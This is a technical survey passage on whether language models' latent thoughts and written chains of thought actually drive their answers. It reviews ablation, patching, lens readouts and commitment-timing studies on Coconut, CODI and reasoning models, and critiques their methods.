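If several thoughts carry the same information, removing them one at a time won't show that the model uses it. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed all the thoughts at once from models based on GPT-2 Small. They tested the models on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about chains of categories. A puzzle may state that every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket and Rex is a dax, and then ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The table gives accuracy in percent.

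| Model | GSM8K | Without thoughts | ProsQA | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Pause tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 30.8 | 39.1 | 96.0 | 91.8 |

The pause-token model goes through Coconut's training stages, but its thoughts are fixed learned vectors, and it doesn't feed hidden states back in as input. The last model sometimes returns to other stages during training.

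Coconut's arithmetic depends heavily on its thoughts as a group, though most of its answers would probably stay the same if any one thought were removed. On ProsQA, it doesn't need the thoughts at all. Some of the drop in arithmetic accuracy without the thoughts could come from the unfamiliar format, because the finished model always has six thoughts before its answer. But a patching test by Aswal and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ran each model on a different problem and copied in all the thoughts from the original one. This restored Coconut's and CODI's original output on arithmetic better than copying states from the question did, but it restored nothing on ProsQA.

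The model trained in mixed stages did better at arithmetic without its wordless thoughts. Some of those stages included written steps, so it may have gone back to writing them out.

Larger models seem to depend less on their thoughts. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that removing every thought from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters changed only 10.7% of answers. Keeping just the first thought lowered this to 8.7%. They call the early thoughts causal hubs, but a difference of two percentage points is weak evidence for that. Small edits to an early thought, aimed at the right answer, changed up to 24.1% of answers, more than twice as many as removing every thought. A thought can evidently push a model towards an answer it could have reached without that thought.

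Aswal and colleagues found a similar result on ProsQA. They identified the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. Removing these directions did not hurt performance, but strongly amplifying them in Coconut and the pause-token model changed many more answers than amplifying random directions. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree, so the categories "used" and "bypassed" are too crude.

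In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped latent thoughts between questions. In four Coconut models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this changed 7.8% to 23.1% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Swapping written chains of thought changed 52.8% to 74.9%. But written chains often state their answer, so a model can copy the answer from the swapped-in chain. The models had also learned to use latent thoughts on logic puzzles, and may never have learned to use them on exam questions.

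Results are similar for models that produce latent thoughts about images. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that replacing the thoughts with noise of the same mean and spread barely changed the answers. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed largely stable in four architectures when uninformative replacements were used. One exception occurred when a model skipped the thoughts altogether, which the paper describes as too harsh a change for that model.

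### When the answer becomes available

Li and colleagues also stopped the reasoning early. They cut it off after thought $k$, made the model answer, and recorded the first $k$ at which the answer to question $i$ was correct:

$$k_i=\min\{k:\hat y_i^{(\le k)}=y_i^*\},\qquad S(k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbf 1[k_i\le k].$$

Here $\hat y_i^{(\le k)}$ is the early answer and $y_i^*$ is the correct answer. If no early answer is correct, $k_i$ is infinite. On CommonsenseQA, $S(k)$ rose quickly over the first few thoughts and then levelled off. On GSM8K, it often kept rising up to the sixth thought. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that more latent computation solves more problems.

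However, $S(k)$ can't fall as $k$ grows, because a question counts as solved once any cut-off has produced the right answer, even if the next cut-off produces a wrong one. A model that guessed independently among five options at every cut-off would score 20% at $k=1$, 49% at $k=3$ and 74% at $k=6$ without reasoning at all. Real answers at neighbouring cut-offs resemble each other, so the inflation is smaller, but a rising curve alone isn't evidence that later thoughts help.

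Plain accuracy at each cut-off avoids the problem because it can go down. Researchers measured it for a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B on three-step word problems. Accuracy rose markedly at the fifth thought and did not improve at the sixth.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe propose a different remedy, which is to record two cut-offs for every question. The first match is the earliest cut-off at which the model gives the same answer as after its full reasoning, and the stable match is the cut-off from which it keeps giving that answer. If the answer matches at two thoughts, differs at three and matches from four onwards, the first match is 2 and the stable match is 4. On ProsQA and a similar logic set, the latent models rarely needed even one thought for a stable match, whereas models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, every model needed at least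 some of its reasoning.

Latent models do well on logic puzzles, and earlier work credited their gains to the latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained individual models to answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent reasoning, so that all three modes learned from the same data. On the logic sets, immediate answers scored within 0.4 percentage points of those given after latent reasoning. The gains apparently came from the training, including its written solutions.

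Results in arithmetic are mixed. Latent thoughts raised the score of the CODI version of GPT-2 by 5.9 points, made almost no difference to the Coconut models, and lowered the score of the CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B by 2.4 points. But in another experiment with three modes, they raised the score of a CODI version of the same Llama model by 4.9 points, from 36.7% to 41.6%. The benefit at this scale seems small enough to depend on details of training.

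This is compatible with the collapse of Coconut's arithmetic in the experiment by Aswal and colleagues. Their Coconut model had not been trained to answer without thoughts, so removing them took away a method it relied on. A model trained to answer both with and without thoughts may do equally well either way.

### How one thought affects the others

To trace how a change spreads, Li and colleagues set thought $t$ to zero and read the model's answer at a later thought $s$. They fed the model the correct answer one token at a time and compared its predictions for each token with those from the ordinary run:

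$$W_{t,s}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i,\,u}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p^{(s)}_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid y^*_{i,<u})\,\Big\|\,p^{(s)}_{\operatorname{do}(t)}(\cdot\mid y^*_{i,<u})\Big),\qquad t<s.$$

The index $u$ runs over the tokens of the answer. With six thoughts, the influence matrix $W$ has 15 entries, one for each pair.

For comparison, Li and colleagues divided written reasoning into up to six steps and applied the same procedure to the hidden state at the end of each step. On GSM8K, at least 60% of the total influence in written reasoning was between neighbouring steps. The share was much lower in latent models, where the strongest connections often skipped several thoughts. In Coconut, many went directly from an early thought to the last one. The researchers describe this as non-local routing.

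Some of the difference arises because a transformer's sixth thought can attend to all five earlier ones, so there is no reason to expect each thought to depend only on the one before it. If all 15 pairs of thoughts had equal influence, neighbouring pairs would account for a third of the total influence.

The matrix also measures total effects, so a large entry doesn't necessarily mean a direct connection. Suppose each thought depends only on the one before it and triples any change it receives. A change of 1 in the first thought becomes 3 in the second and 9 in the third. The first thought then has its largest measured influence on the third, even though it affects the third only through the second. The graphs in the paper keep only the strongest outgoing connection of each thought, so they would show a connection from the first thought to the third and omit the one from the first to the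 second.

The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. Overwriting a latent thought removes the whole step, but a written step consists of many tokens, so changing the state at the last one leaves the earlier ones available to later steps.

### What a thought contains

A lens sometimes shows ordinary arithmetic in the thoughts. In one problem, the model has to work out how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the output layer to the thoughts of a Coconut version of GPT-2, the top words included 30, then 40, then 70, the three results a person would write down.

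To check this at scale, they searched the top ten words at each thought for a complete known solution, with every number appearing before the result that uses it. They found such a solution for 93% of the problems the Coconut model got right, if numbers could also come from the question, and for 65% to 71% with the other three models. For wrong answers, the rate fell to between 24% and 36%. The best of five solutions taken from unrelated problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time.

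Dilgren and Wiegreffe also looked for solutions without knowing them in advance. They guessed which calculation produced the number at a thought, changed one of its inputs in the question, and checked whether the number changed accordingly. Under the strictest version of this check, they recovered a full solution for 67% of the problems that the Coconut version of GPT-2 got right. The check shows that the number depends on the question, but not that the answer depends on the number, and they don't claim that it does.

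Patching experiments on a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B test that second link. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people and then each member recruits 2 more, so the results are 8, 16 and 24. The logit lens showed the first result at the third thought and the second at the fifth. Researchers then replaced these thoughts with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate result, but dropped notably when they had a different one. When the fifth thought was changed to represent another number, the model gave the answer implied by that number in only a minority of cases, but far more often than with a random vector.

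The thoughts were only partly sufficient for a correct answer. When the researchers averaged away the specific numbers in the question, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% in ordinary runs. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate results did equally well, so the recovery seems to come from those results. The rest of the model's accuracy must depend on information it takes directly from the question.

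A tuned lens trained on CODI's thoughts failed on the model's other hidden states. With most versions of this lens, "Therefore" appeared among the top words only after the third thought, as though the model had reached a conclusion. But a version trained only on the fifth thought also showed the word at earlier thoughts, so its appearance may partly reflect what the lens learned in training.

### Fewer steps than the problem has

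Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a task with known intermediate results. The model receives numbers $x_1,x_2,\dots$ and has to compute

$$s_1=x_1,\qquad s_t=s_{t-1}x_t+1 \pmod{50}.$$

For the inputs 4, 9 and 3, the intermediate result $s_2$ is 37. The answer is 12, the remainder when 112 is divided by 50.

With three inputs, the logit lens showed $s_2$ at all six thoughts. Attention carried the last input straight to the position where the model gives its answer, and that input didn't appear in the thoughts.

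To confirm this, Liang and Pan changed one input and copied states from the original run into the new one. When they changed the last input, copying the thoughts never restored the original answer, but copying the state at the answer position could restore it every time. When they changed the second input, copying the state at the opening marker could fully restore the answer. Copying the first thought restored it in around 80% of cases and copying the second in around 70%, but copying the later thoughts never did. So $s_2$ is readable in the last thoughts, but changing it there has no effect.

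With four inputs, both intermediate results appeared in the thoughts. With five or more, even with 32, the lens reliably showed only the last one or two intermediate results. Varying the number of thoughts between 1 and 20 didn't produce a longer chain. The number of latent thoughts therefore doesn't indicate how many steps the model works through.

This can work because many updates erase information. For example, multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible values, whatever the earlier result was. An update gives the same value for different earlier results whenever $x_t$ shares a factor with 50, as 29 of the 49 possible inputs do. The answer therefore often depends mainly on the last few inputs.

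If the modulus is a prime number such as 41, no update merges results, so the whole history matters. In this case accuracy dropped sharply, and no intermediate results appeared in the thoughts. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a second task without modular arithmetic, where they could directly set how many updates merged results. The models were very small and the tasks artificial, but the results show that a model can do well on long problems without carrying out every step.

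### Transplanted thoughts

Chang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a sequence of latent thoughts is a plan that can be transferred between problems. They copied all the thoughts from one problem into another and checked whether the answer shifted towards the donor problem's answer. The answer changed in 2.5% of cases, and 48.3% of transplants counted as shifts towards the donor's answer. With written chains, the answer changed in 95.0% of cases, and 30.0% of transplants counted as such shifts. They conclude that latent thoughts transfer plans better than text does.

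That depends on what the directional score measures, and the paper gives no formula or chance level for it. If the score is the share of transplants that made the donor's answer more likely by any amount, an irrelevant change would score about 50%, because it would raise the answer's probability about as often as it lowered it. A score of 48.3% would then be no better than chance.

The score could instead be the share of changed answers that matched the donor's. In that case, about 1.2% of transplants (48.3% of 2.5%) transferred an answer, compared with 28.5% for written chains. Either way, the result gives no evidence that latent thoughts carry a plan from one problem to another. The experiments that replaced single thoughts in the CODI version of Llama are better evidence of transferable content, because the researchers knew which number they were transferring and compared the result with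 random vectors.

### One candidate or several

Latent thoughts, unlike written words, need not commit a model to one option, which is one of their main theoretical attractions. When it is unclear whether to continue from "wug" or "zug", the model might represent both and continue from both at once, which researchers call superposition.

Coconut's developers reported that when they read its thoughts as words on ProsQA, early ones gave weight to several categories that could come next, and later ones concentrated on those that led to the answer. They compared this to a breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a tree one level at a time.

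*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains how training could produce such behaviour. It analyses a score that controls how strongly the model prefers one continuation over another, and shows that under mild conditions the score stays bounded during Coconut training. The bound matters because the softmax, which turns scores into weights, gives almost no weight to an option whose score is far below another's. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%, while scores of 20 and 10 give the first option nearly all the weight.

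The evidence from pretrained models mostly points against a search that runs through the thoughts. Aswal and colleagues found the same search-like pattern in their pause-token model, which has no feedback between thoughts. When they kept the feedback but mixed the training stages, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore seems to come from the order of training rather than from a search.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, fine-tuned four models with Coconut. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer was already the leading candidate before the first thought, whereas a model with written reasoning favoured the correct next category until the last step. They conclude that the Coconut model finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it through its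 thoughts.

They also examined Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training and feeds the model an average of word vectors, weighted by their probabilities. In the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, this average was nearly the same as the vector for the top word. The uncertainty was typically about that of a choice between two words with probabilities of 96% and 4%, so there was little superposition. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites a further result against superposition. Training Coconut and CODI on several valid solutions per problem didn't help, though it might have helped a model that could hold several paths at once.

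Li and colleagues got two different answers from the same models. They used yes-or-no questions from a set called StrategyQA and kept those on which repeated sampling produced both answers. At each thought they estimated the probabilities of yes and no, and took the smaller of the two:

$$SS(t)=\min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\,p_{\text{no}}(t)\big).$$

The score $SS(t)$ is 0.5 when the two answers are equally likely and close to 0 when one dominates. It was low from the first thought on when the researchers scored the answers with the model's own output, but with a probe on the hidden state it was much higher and fell only at the last thought. They infer that the output leans towards one answer early, while the alternative stays available in the hidden states until late.

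Neither readout shows when the model commits to an answer. A model whose output always leaned towards "yes" would score low at every thought, even on runs that ended in "no". The paper's main text says the probe reads the model's next-word probabilities in a fixed context, but the appendix describes a classifier trained to predict the final answer. If the probe was a classifier, a high score might mean only that it couldn't predict the final answer. It would give the maximum score of 0.5 to a state with no information about the answer, although that state would represent neither candidate.

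The best evidence for superposition comes from small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. In these models, the thoughts assigned more probability to the correct next category than to its wrong neighbours, but the neighbours still received substantial probability. Without thoughts, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%.

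The fall in accuracy may overstate how much the model's answers depend on the content of its thoughts. These models learned to name the first category on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on, so the number of thoughts also indicates which category to name. A model with no thoughts may be answering a different question, which would explain why it scores so far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

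Width mattered more than depth among models with about 15 million parameters. A model with 2 layers and vectors of 768 numbers solved 96.0% of the puzzles, but only 30.9% without its thoughts. A model with 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers solved 72.4%, and 70.0% without its thoughts. A vector that has to hold several candidates at once presumably needs more numbers, and a deeper model can do more of the search before its first thought.

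### Thoughts designed to be readable

*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how the latent thoughts of Coconut and CODI can collapse into nearly identical states when training uses more of them. A newer method, SIM-CoT, counters this by using an extra decoder during training to tie each thought to the corresponding written step.

*J-CoT* (2026) builds on the word directions of the Jacobian lens. It passes a list of weights for vocabulary entries from one thought to the next, whereas Coconut passes the whole hidden state. Researchers can therefore read everything passed between thoughts, although the layers in between still compute with full hidden states. Readable thoughts would still need the same tests as any other step, and Aswal and colleagues warn that making a model depend more on its thoughts doesn't by itself make them a faithful account of its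 reasoning.

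## Written reasoning and the moment the answer is settled

A model may settle on its answer before it writes the first step of its chain of thought. The written steps might then have no effect on the decision, even if they are all correct. Researchers test this by comparing when the answer appears in the text with when it appears in the hidden states, and by editing individual steps to see whether the answer changes.

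### Available, settled, stated and fixed

Suppose a model writes $T$ steps and then gives an answer. After step $k$, a readout assigns that answer a probability $p_k$. The readout may be a lens, a trained probe, or the model's own reply when researchers stop it and ask for an answer. With a threshold $\tau$, two points can be defined:

$$k_{\text{available}}=\min\{k:p_k>\tau\},\qquad k_{\text{committed}}=\min\{k:p_j>\tau\ \text{for all } j\ge k\}.$$

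An answer is available from the first step at which the readout gives it a probability above a set threshold. The model commits to its final answer at the step from which that answer's probability stays above the threshold. If the probabilities over six steps are 0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.3, the answer is available after step 1 but the model commits to it only at step 4. The first match and stable match for latent thoughts differ in the same way. Commitment can be identified only after the later steps have been checked, because a high probability at step 4 doesn't rule out a drop at step 5.

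An answer is stated once the text contains it, which may happen before or after commitment. It is fixed if no further text would change it. This is a stronger property than commitment, which describes only the run that took place. A model that favoured 360 from step 4 to the end might still have switched to 350 if step 5 had contained a mistake. Testing whether an answer is fixed therefore requires an intervention.

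### Answers readable before the first step

Zahedi and colleagues looked for answers in the hidden states of the question, which cannot depend on the reasoning that follows. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions with the instruction to think step by step, and kept the 258 that it answered correctly. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the reasoning began.

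One prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House is located. The Jacobian lens ranks "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25 of 34, long before the model writes "Australia". The table shows how often this happened for each type of question. As a control, the researchers looked for a plausible wrong answer.

| Type of question | Correct answers | Readable with logit lens | Readable with Jacobian lens | Wrong answer readable |
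|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of one fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop, combining two facts | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial, with several steps of deduction or tracking | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The retrieval result is unsurprising, since those questions need no intermediate steps. The multi-hop and serial questions do need them, and the control shows that the lenses were not just listing words of the right kind. For the ordering puzzles, the right answer was no more readable than the wrong one, so the model apparently solves them while it writes. The wrong answer may have scored higher on these puzzles because the researchers used the highest-ranked of several wrong candidates.

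The percentages cover only correctly answered questions, so they leave out more than half of the multi-hop set. If the model tends to fail on questions where it can't form the answer in advance, the percentage for all multi-hop questions would be lower.

Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the model used the answers that were available before the reasoning. The model may have worked out each answer again from its written steps. In the same model, Texas was readable at the last token of the Dallas question, but swapping it there rarely changed the capital. An early reading of "Canberra" is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was unnecessary.

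### An agreement score for each trace

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Wenkai Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed answers through the whole chain of thought. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, knowledge and science.

A program splits each text into steps at line breaks, sentence endings and words such as "therefore". At the end of every step, the logit lens gives the probability $p_t$ of the correct answer's token. A probability above 0.3 counts as internal commitment. The program also checks whether the correct answer has appeared in the text so far, and sets $c_t$ to 1 if it has and to 0 otherwise. The agreement score is the share of steps at which the two signals match:

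$$A=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\Big[\mathbf 1[p_t>0.3]=c_t\Big].$$

An invented trace for the earlier problem about 600 employees, whose answer is 360, shows how this works.

| Step | Text | $p_t$ for 360 | Above 0.3 | 360 in the text | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% of 600 is 180. | 0.05 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | 10% of 600 is 60. | 0.08 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | Together that makes 240. | 0.62 | yes | no | no |
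| 4 | The rest got neither. | 0.63 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | Nobody is in both groups. | 0.63 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | 600 − 240 = 360. | 0.97 | yes | yes | yes |

The signals match at three of the six steps, so the score is 50%. The lens shows commitment three steps before the text contains the answer.

The score averaged 61.9% across all models and benchmarks. It varied more between benchmarks than between models, and ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA to 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions. The average barely changed with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5.

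Wenkai Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest type, with 58.0% of the mismatches, covers steps where the answer's probability hardly changes, such as steps 4 and 5 in the example. They call these "confabulated steps" and conclude that most mismatches occur after the model has committed to its answer, while it keeps writing text that looks like deliberation.

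### What the score can and can't detect

The method checks only for the correct answer. If that answer is 360 but a model settles on 350 at step 1 and never mentions 360, both signals stay negative and the agreement score is 100%, even though the model committed to an answer from the start. This problem arose in a separate test on 40 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Llama 3.1 8B initially got none right, yet its agreement score on that benchmark was 77.9%.

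Searching for the answer by matching text also causes errors. A model going through multiple-choice options can mention the right one long before choosing it, and the program would count that mention as stating the answer.

A more basic problem is that the lens is applied to the hidden state at the end of a sentence, which is used to predict the first word of the next sentence, and that word is rarely the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model derives that a sum is at least 16, but at the end of that step the lens gives "16" a probability of 0.00. One step later, the model writes "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability is 1.00. The text already contained the number when the probability was 0.00, so the lens seems to have detected when the model stated its answer rather than when it found it. The paper acknowledges that the lens may capture commitment to the answer's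 token rather than knowledge of the solution.

These errors affect the 58.0% figure too. A step counts as confabulated if the two signals disagree and the probability changes by less than 0.02, but the probability doesn't have to be high. If the text mentioned 360 at step 2 while the lens stayed near zero throughout, steps 2 to 6 would all count as confabulated, even though the lens never showed a commitment.

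The paper's breakdown suggests that such cases are common. About 85% of confabulated steps come from traces in which the lens did not show commitment two or more steps before the text contained the answer. In such a trace, at most one step can fall between the two events. The other steps presumably come from traces in which the text contains the answer while the lens's probability is low, or in which the correct answer never appears in the text. The two signals therefore often disagree in this study, but the 58.0% is not a reliable estimate of how many mismatches follow commitment.

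Wenkai Li and colleagues also report that in 314 traces, the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step. They see this as a sign that the steps are empty. But a step where the model revised its answer would have shown a large change in probability, so it would not have been counted as confabulated.

### Removing the answer direction and replacing the text

To test whether the signal from the lens affects the output, Wenkai Li and colleagues edited the hidden state along the answer token's output direction $\hat d$:

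$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d,\qquad \alpha\in\{1,3,5,10\}.$$

Editing a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at 86% of its depth had the largest effect, switching the final answer between right and wrong on 55% of 20 ProsQA puzzles. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the maximum was 38% of 60 puzzles. On GPQA-Diamond, no edit switched more than 10% of answers.

The published rates use the strength that changed the answer's probability most. The edit multiplies the state's component along $\hat d$ by $1-\alpha$, so only $\alpha=1$ removes it, while $\alpha=10$ reverses it and makes it nine times as large. At strengths of 5 and 10, some outputs broke down into repeated fragments of the answer word. The results include no comparison with a random direction of equal size, so part of the effect may be general damage. Even a clean removal would mainly show that this direction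 helps the model say the answer, which could be true even if the model had not settled on that answer several steps earlier.

The text-replacement test is more relevant to whether late steps matter. In 1,733 traces, the researchers replaced one confabulated step with equally long text from a confabulated step in another trace, left the rest unchanged, and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighbouring step lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and replacing a randomly chosen step lowered it by 2.1.

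The selected steps therefore matter less than the others, but the others also matter little, at least individually, perhaps because the remaining text contains the same information or even the answer itself. The average also hides opposite effects, since some confabulated steps improve the answer and others make it worse. Replacing one lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, but raised it by 9.7 points on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects.

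In a third test, the researchers cut the text off at a confabulated step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. However, they had chosen the confabulated step where the correct answer had the highest probability, so higher accuracy was to be expected. The comparison shows that the answer was available at that step, but it does not show that the later text was useless.

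### Asking for the answer early

Researchers can avoid reading the wrong position by interrupting the model and asking it for an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with two others on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The first uses probes trained to predict the model's final choice from its hidden states. In the second, a separate language model reads the text so far and judges which answer, if any, the reasoning has reached.

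Probes that read a single token's state performed near chance. The successful probes used attention to combine the states of all reasoning tokens up to that point. Information about the answer is evidently spread over many positions, which is another reason to doubt readings taken only at the ends of sentences.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the probes and early answers were already accurate at the start of the reasoning, well before the separate reader could identify an answer in the text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the reader improved. The difference between their slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. The researchers call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer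 but the text doesn't reveal it.

The measure captures the delay between an answer becoming available and being stated. The word "performative" suggests more, because a model could have a likely answer from the start and still use the text to check it. The gap also depends partly on the instructions to the separate reader, which had to reply "N/A" if the text was not sufficient and so was not supposed to guess, even when the question was easy.

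Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, interrupted three other models after every sentence. They kept only traces in which the model could not answer correctly without reasoning and the reasoning clearly raised its confidence. Let $p_i$ now be the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence $i$. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest increase:

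$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1}).$$

Every trace has a largest increase, and therefore a boundary, so the evidence for a sudden decision is the size of that increase. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma model, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. Before the boundary, models sometimes gave other answers with high confidence and later abandoned them, so part of the written reasoning was clearly needed to reach the final answer.

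This method tracks the model's own final answer, whether or not it is correct, so it avoids one of the main weaknesses of the agreement score. But interrupting the model changes its task. An answer requested after sentence 10 shows what the model can produce from the text so far, but the model may not have settled on that answer in the uninterrupted run.

### Changing one written step

The most direct way to test a written step is to alter it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, added small random amounts to the numbers in a step. They then measured how the model's confidence in its original final answer $y^*$ changed, if it had to answer immediately after that step. They did this once with the earlier steps $C$ intact and once with altered numbers in those steps too, written $C'$. If $s$ is the original step and $s'$ the altered one,

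$$\begin{aligned}
N&=P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s'),\\
S&=P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s'),\\
\mathrm{TTS}(s)&=\tfrac12\big(|N|+|S|\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The first difference tests whether a step is necessary when the context is sound, and the second tests whether it is sufficient when the context is faulty. Zhao, Sun and colleagues explain in an earlier summary of the work that a checking step's influence may appear only in the second test.

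For example, suppose a model solves a problem and then checks the result. Altering the check lowers the model's confidence only from 0.97 to 0.96, because the solution is still there. If the solution is altered, altering the check as well lowers confidence from 0.60 to 0.20. The check's score is the average of these two drops, $\tfrac12(0.01+0.40)=0.205$. A test of necessity alone would have given 0.01 and missed the check's contribution.

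Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score of at most 0.005 decorative. On competition mathematics, such steps made up nearly 60% of the reasoning steps in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. They appeared throughout the reasoning, between high-scoring steps.

The label is too broad, though, because the model has to answer right after the step. In a long calculation, the first of ten results may be essential, but the model can't yet give the final answer with or without it. If its confidence in that answer is 0.02 in both cases, the step scores zero. This would help explain why intermediate calculations account for most of the low scores, and why later steps score higher on average.

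Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The scores therefore identify text the model doesn't need when it has the rest. They don't show that the model could have produced the rest without that text, because a later step may contain the result of a deleted one. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on shortened reasoning and reported 66% fewer tokens on the mathematics set, but their token counts fell from 732 to 488, a reduction of a third, with accuracy unchanged at 88%.

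They also tried to control whether a model uses a step. They took the difference between the average hidden states of high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the states of an altered step that the model had been ignoring. In a Qwen model, this turned a right answer into a wrong one in 50% to 56% of cases at the best layer, compared with at most 4% for random vectors. However, any wrong answer counted, including ones that did not follow from the altered numbers. Subtracting the difference to make the model disregard a harmful step worked in 91% of cases for Nemotron on one benchmark, but random vectors worked in 77%, so this result is much weaker evidence that the difference specifically controls whether the model uses a step.

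Another method leaves the text intact but stops later tokens from attending to a chosen step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied it to written addition by three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. Blocking attention to a step that used a carry changed later predictions more in the two later versions than in the earliest one. Blocking attention to a repetition of the problem or to formatting had little effect in any version.

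Dalton also gave each version the chains of thought written by the others. Chains from the last version, which had been through reinforcement learning, led to more correct answers in all three versions. So the text must contain something a model can use, whichever version wrote it. The hidden states were much harder to control. Probes could read the carries in them, but patching in states from a problem with the opposite carry produced the expected answer in none of 64 cases. A trained search for the right direction succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases.

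### Unlearning a step

Edits to the text can also underestimate a step's importance. If the model rewrites what follows, it may notice the mistake and correct it. If the later text stays in place, that text may still contain the original result. Guanda Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, avoid both problems by changing the model's weights. They briefly train the model to make step $n$ unlikely after the preceding text $h_n$, while an additional penalty keeps its predictions on other reasoning close to the original ones. They then compare how confident the two versions are in the answer $a_n$ that the original model would give before writing the step:

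$$c_n=\big|\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n\mid h_n)-\ell_{\text{unlearned}}(a_n\mid h_n)\big|,$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer. The result is the step's interventional credit.

Unlearning steps with high credit changed many more answers than unlearning steps with low credit, even after the researchers subtracted the changes that resampling alone produces. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was about equal after both kinds of unlearning, so greater general damage does not seem to explain the difference. On 50 correct traces, deleting the steps with the lowest credit preserved accuracy better than deleting steps that received little attention or that the model wrote with little uncertainty.

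But the formula measures whether the ability to produce step $n$ already supports the answer the model would give before writing it. Because the formula omits the step's text, it is closer to a test of an internal step than of a written one. If a model needs to write down an intermediate result before it can use it, that sentence could be essential and still score low. Guanda Li and colleagues found the measure useful in training, where it helped shorten responses by up to 62% without lowering average accuracy, but this doesn't show which written steps a particular decision depended on.

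### Idle text or a check that found nothing

Most of the evidence that late text doesn't affect the answer comes from runs in which nothing goes wrong. The models that Scalena and colleagues studied stayed confident after the commitment boundary, even while writing sentences that appeared to question the answer. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once a probe reached 95% confidence, which cut token use on MMLU by 80% and kept 97% of the accuracy.

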